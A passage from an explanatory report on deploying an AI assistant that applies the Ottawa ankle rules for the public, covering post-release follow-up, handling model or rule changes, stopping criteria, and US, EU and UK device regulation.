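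Halfway through the study, the researchers switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the main figures combine results from both versions.

### Monitoring after release

Follow-up should continue after the study ends. A few days after telling someone to stay at home, the assistant can ask whether they are walking better and whether they have seen a clinician. The developer should phone a random sample of those who don't reply.

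Members of an FDA advisory committee suggested reviewing chat transcripts periodically, reporting errors to the manufacturer, and keeping a central database of errors, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. These measures would catch many faults, such as a misread answer. But a transcript ends before anyone knows whether the patient's ankle was broken, so reviewers can't find every missed fracture by reading it.

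Overrides are also worth recording. If a nurse sends someone to hospital after the rule cleared them, the reason may be a finding the rule doesn't include, such as severe swelling. If many users go to hospital after being told to stay at home, the assistant is preventing fewer trips than its advice suggests, and the builder should ask those users why they went.

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, partly because studies before release can bankrupt a company, though it sells services to such companies. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in practice. For an assistant that tells people to stay at home, the trade is reasonable only if the monitoring includes follow-up of those people.

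#### Changes to the model or the rule

A company that supplies a language model may update it without the builder asking. Innolitics advises builders to negotiate a fixed version and advance notice of changes, and proposes repeating a standard test every night to catch unannounced changes.

After a change of model or prompt, rerunning saved conversations shows whether the assistant extracts the same findings, but not whether it would have asked the same questions. The builder therefore also needs to test it with scripted patients who answer whatever it asks, and to follow up the first few hundred real users more closely.

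When researchers publish a new version of a rule, the builder has to check its validation and scope again, as well as test the software. If the builder's own clinicians edit a rule, the edited version counts as a new rule. Every conversation record should include the versions of the model, prompt and rule, so that the builder can trace a rise in misses to a change.

#### When to withdraw a rule

A builder should decide before release what results would lead it to switch a rule off. Otherwise, each miss will look like an exception. Suppose the study found a fracture risk of 0.4% among people told to stay at home, and the threshold is 2%. For every 500 of these people followed up, the builder would expect two fractures, or ten if the risk had risen to 2%. If it suspended the rule at six or more fractures, it would have a false alarm in about 2% of batches when the risk was unchanged, and would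 detect a rise to 2% about 93% of the time.

Other reasons to suspend the rule might be:

- a serious injury to someone the assistant told to stay at home, until clinicians have reviewed the case
- a clear rise in misses in one language or age group, even if the overall rate is stable
- follow-up that reaches too few people to detect a problem
- a rule that clears almost nobody, which makes the questions pointless

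The builder also needs to choose what replaces the rule, such as a triage protocol or advice to see a doctor, and to test that the switch works.

### The regulatory position

Regulators treat software largely according to its intended purpose, so the same ankle rule can fall under different requirements depending on who uses it and what the developer says the product does.

#### United States

American law exempts some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, but only if it is for health professionals who can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) states that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers is a medical device. An assistant that applies the Ottawa rules for the public therefore can't use this exemption.

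Software that counts as a device doesn't always need the FDA's approval. The FDA says its existing digital health policies still apply to software for patients, and under one of them it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for some low-risk software. Its examples include symptom questionnaires that recommend a type of health care facility and symptom checklists that advise when to consult a professional. A fixed ankle questionnaire seems to fit, but it is less clear whether a conversation with a language model does.

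According to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), the guidance also refers builders to a document on the clinical evaluation of medical software, but the FDA had withdrawn that document on 7 January.

The August discussion paper may point to stricter treatment, although the FDA says it is neither guidance nor a proposed change of policy. The paper rates a function by how directly it guides action and how bad a wrong answer would be. In the summary by Innolitics, advice on whether to go to an emergency department for chest pain rates high, and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the rating. Sending everyone to the emergency department counts as a harm, so blanket escalation wouldn't be a safe choice under this approach. The FDA would also test the product as users receive it, not the language model alone.

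The law firm Covington (2026) points out that the paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions are devices. RAPS reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency was still planning its policy in early November.

A product from UpDoc, cleared by the FDA in December 2025, is a precedent for keeping decisions in code. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, with clinicians supervising.

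#### European Union

Rule 11 of the EU's medical device regulation deals specifically with software. Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations* explains that the rule's first part covers software that provides information used for diagnostic or treatment decisions. Such software is in class IIa or higher, so an outside body has to assess it before sale. An assistant that tells someone they don't need an X-ray probably falls under this rule.

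In June 2025, the MDCG, a group representing the EU member states, revised its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025). The guidance isn't legally binding.

*Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the broad capabilities of general-purpose models conflict with the regulation's approach to risk management, which requires a manufacturer to define and control a product's risks. A manufacturer can do this more easily for an assistant limited to a few complaints, each with a named rule.

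#### United Kingdom

Great Britain accepts either its own UKCA mark or the European CE mark, while Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation, according to techUK, a trade association. The UK regulator, the MHRA, has guidance on this kind of product, *Appendix 1 symptom checkers*. Software that only directs people to suitable care, such as a GP or A&E, is unlikely to be a medical device, but software that indicates how likely a condition is may be one. Symptom checkers that count as devices are in class I, the lowest, unless they allow direct diagnosis, which puts them in class IIa.

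Telling someone "you're unlikely to have a break that needs a cast" might therefore bring an assistant under the device rules, while "see your GP tomorrow" might not. A builder shouldn't make the advice less informative to avoid regulation, because the person at home faces the same risk either way.

These classes may change. In 2026, the MHRA published draft requirements for devices entering the market, and HSJ (2026) reports that regulatory leaders are worried about how the draft classifies software. An earlier proposal, *Chapter 10 Software as a Medical Device*, would have tied the class of medical software more closely to its risk. Separate regulations on the monitoring of devices after sale are already law, according to Taylor Wessing's *The current position of the MHRA on regulating software and AI*.
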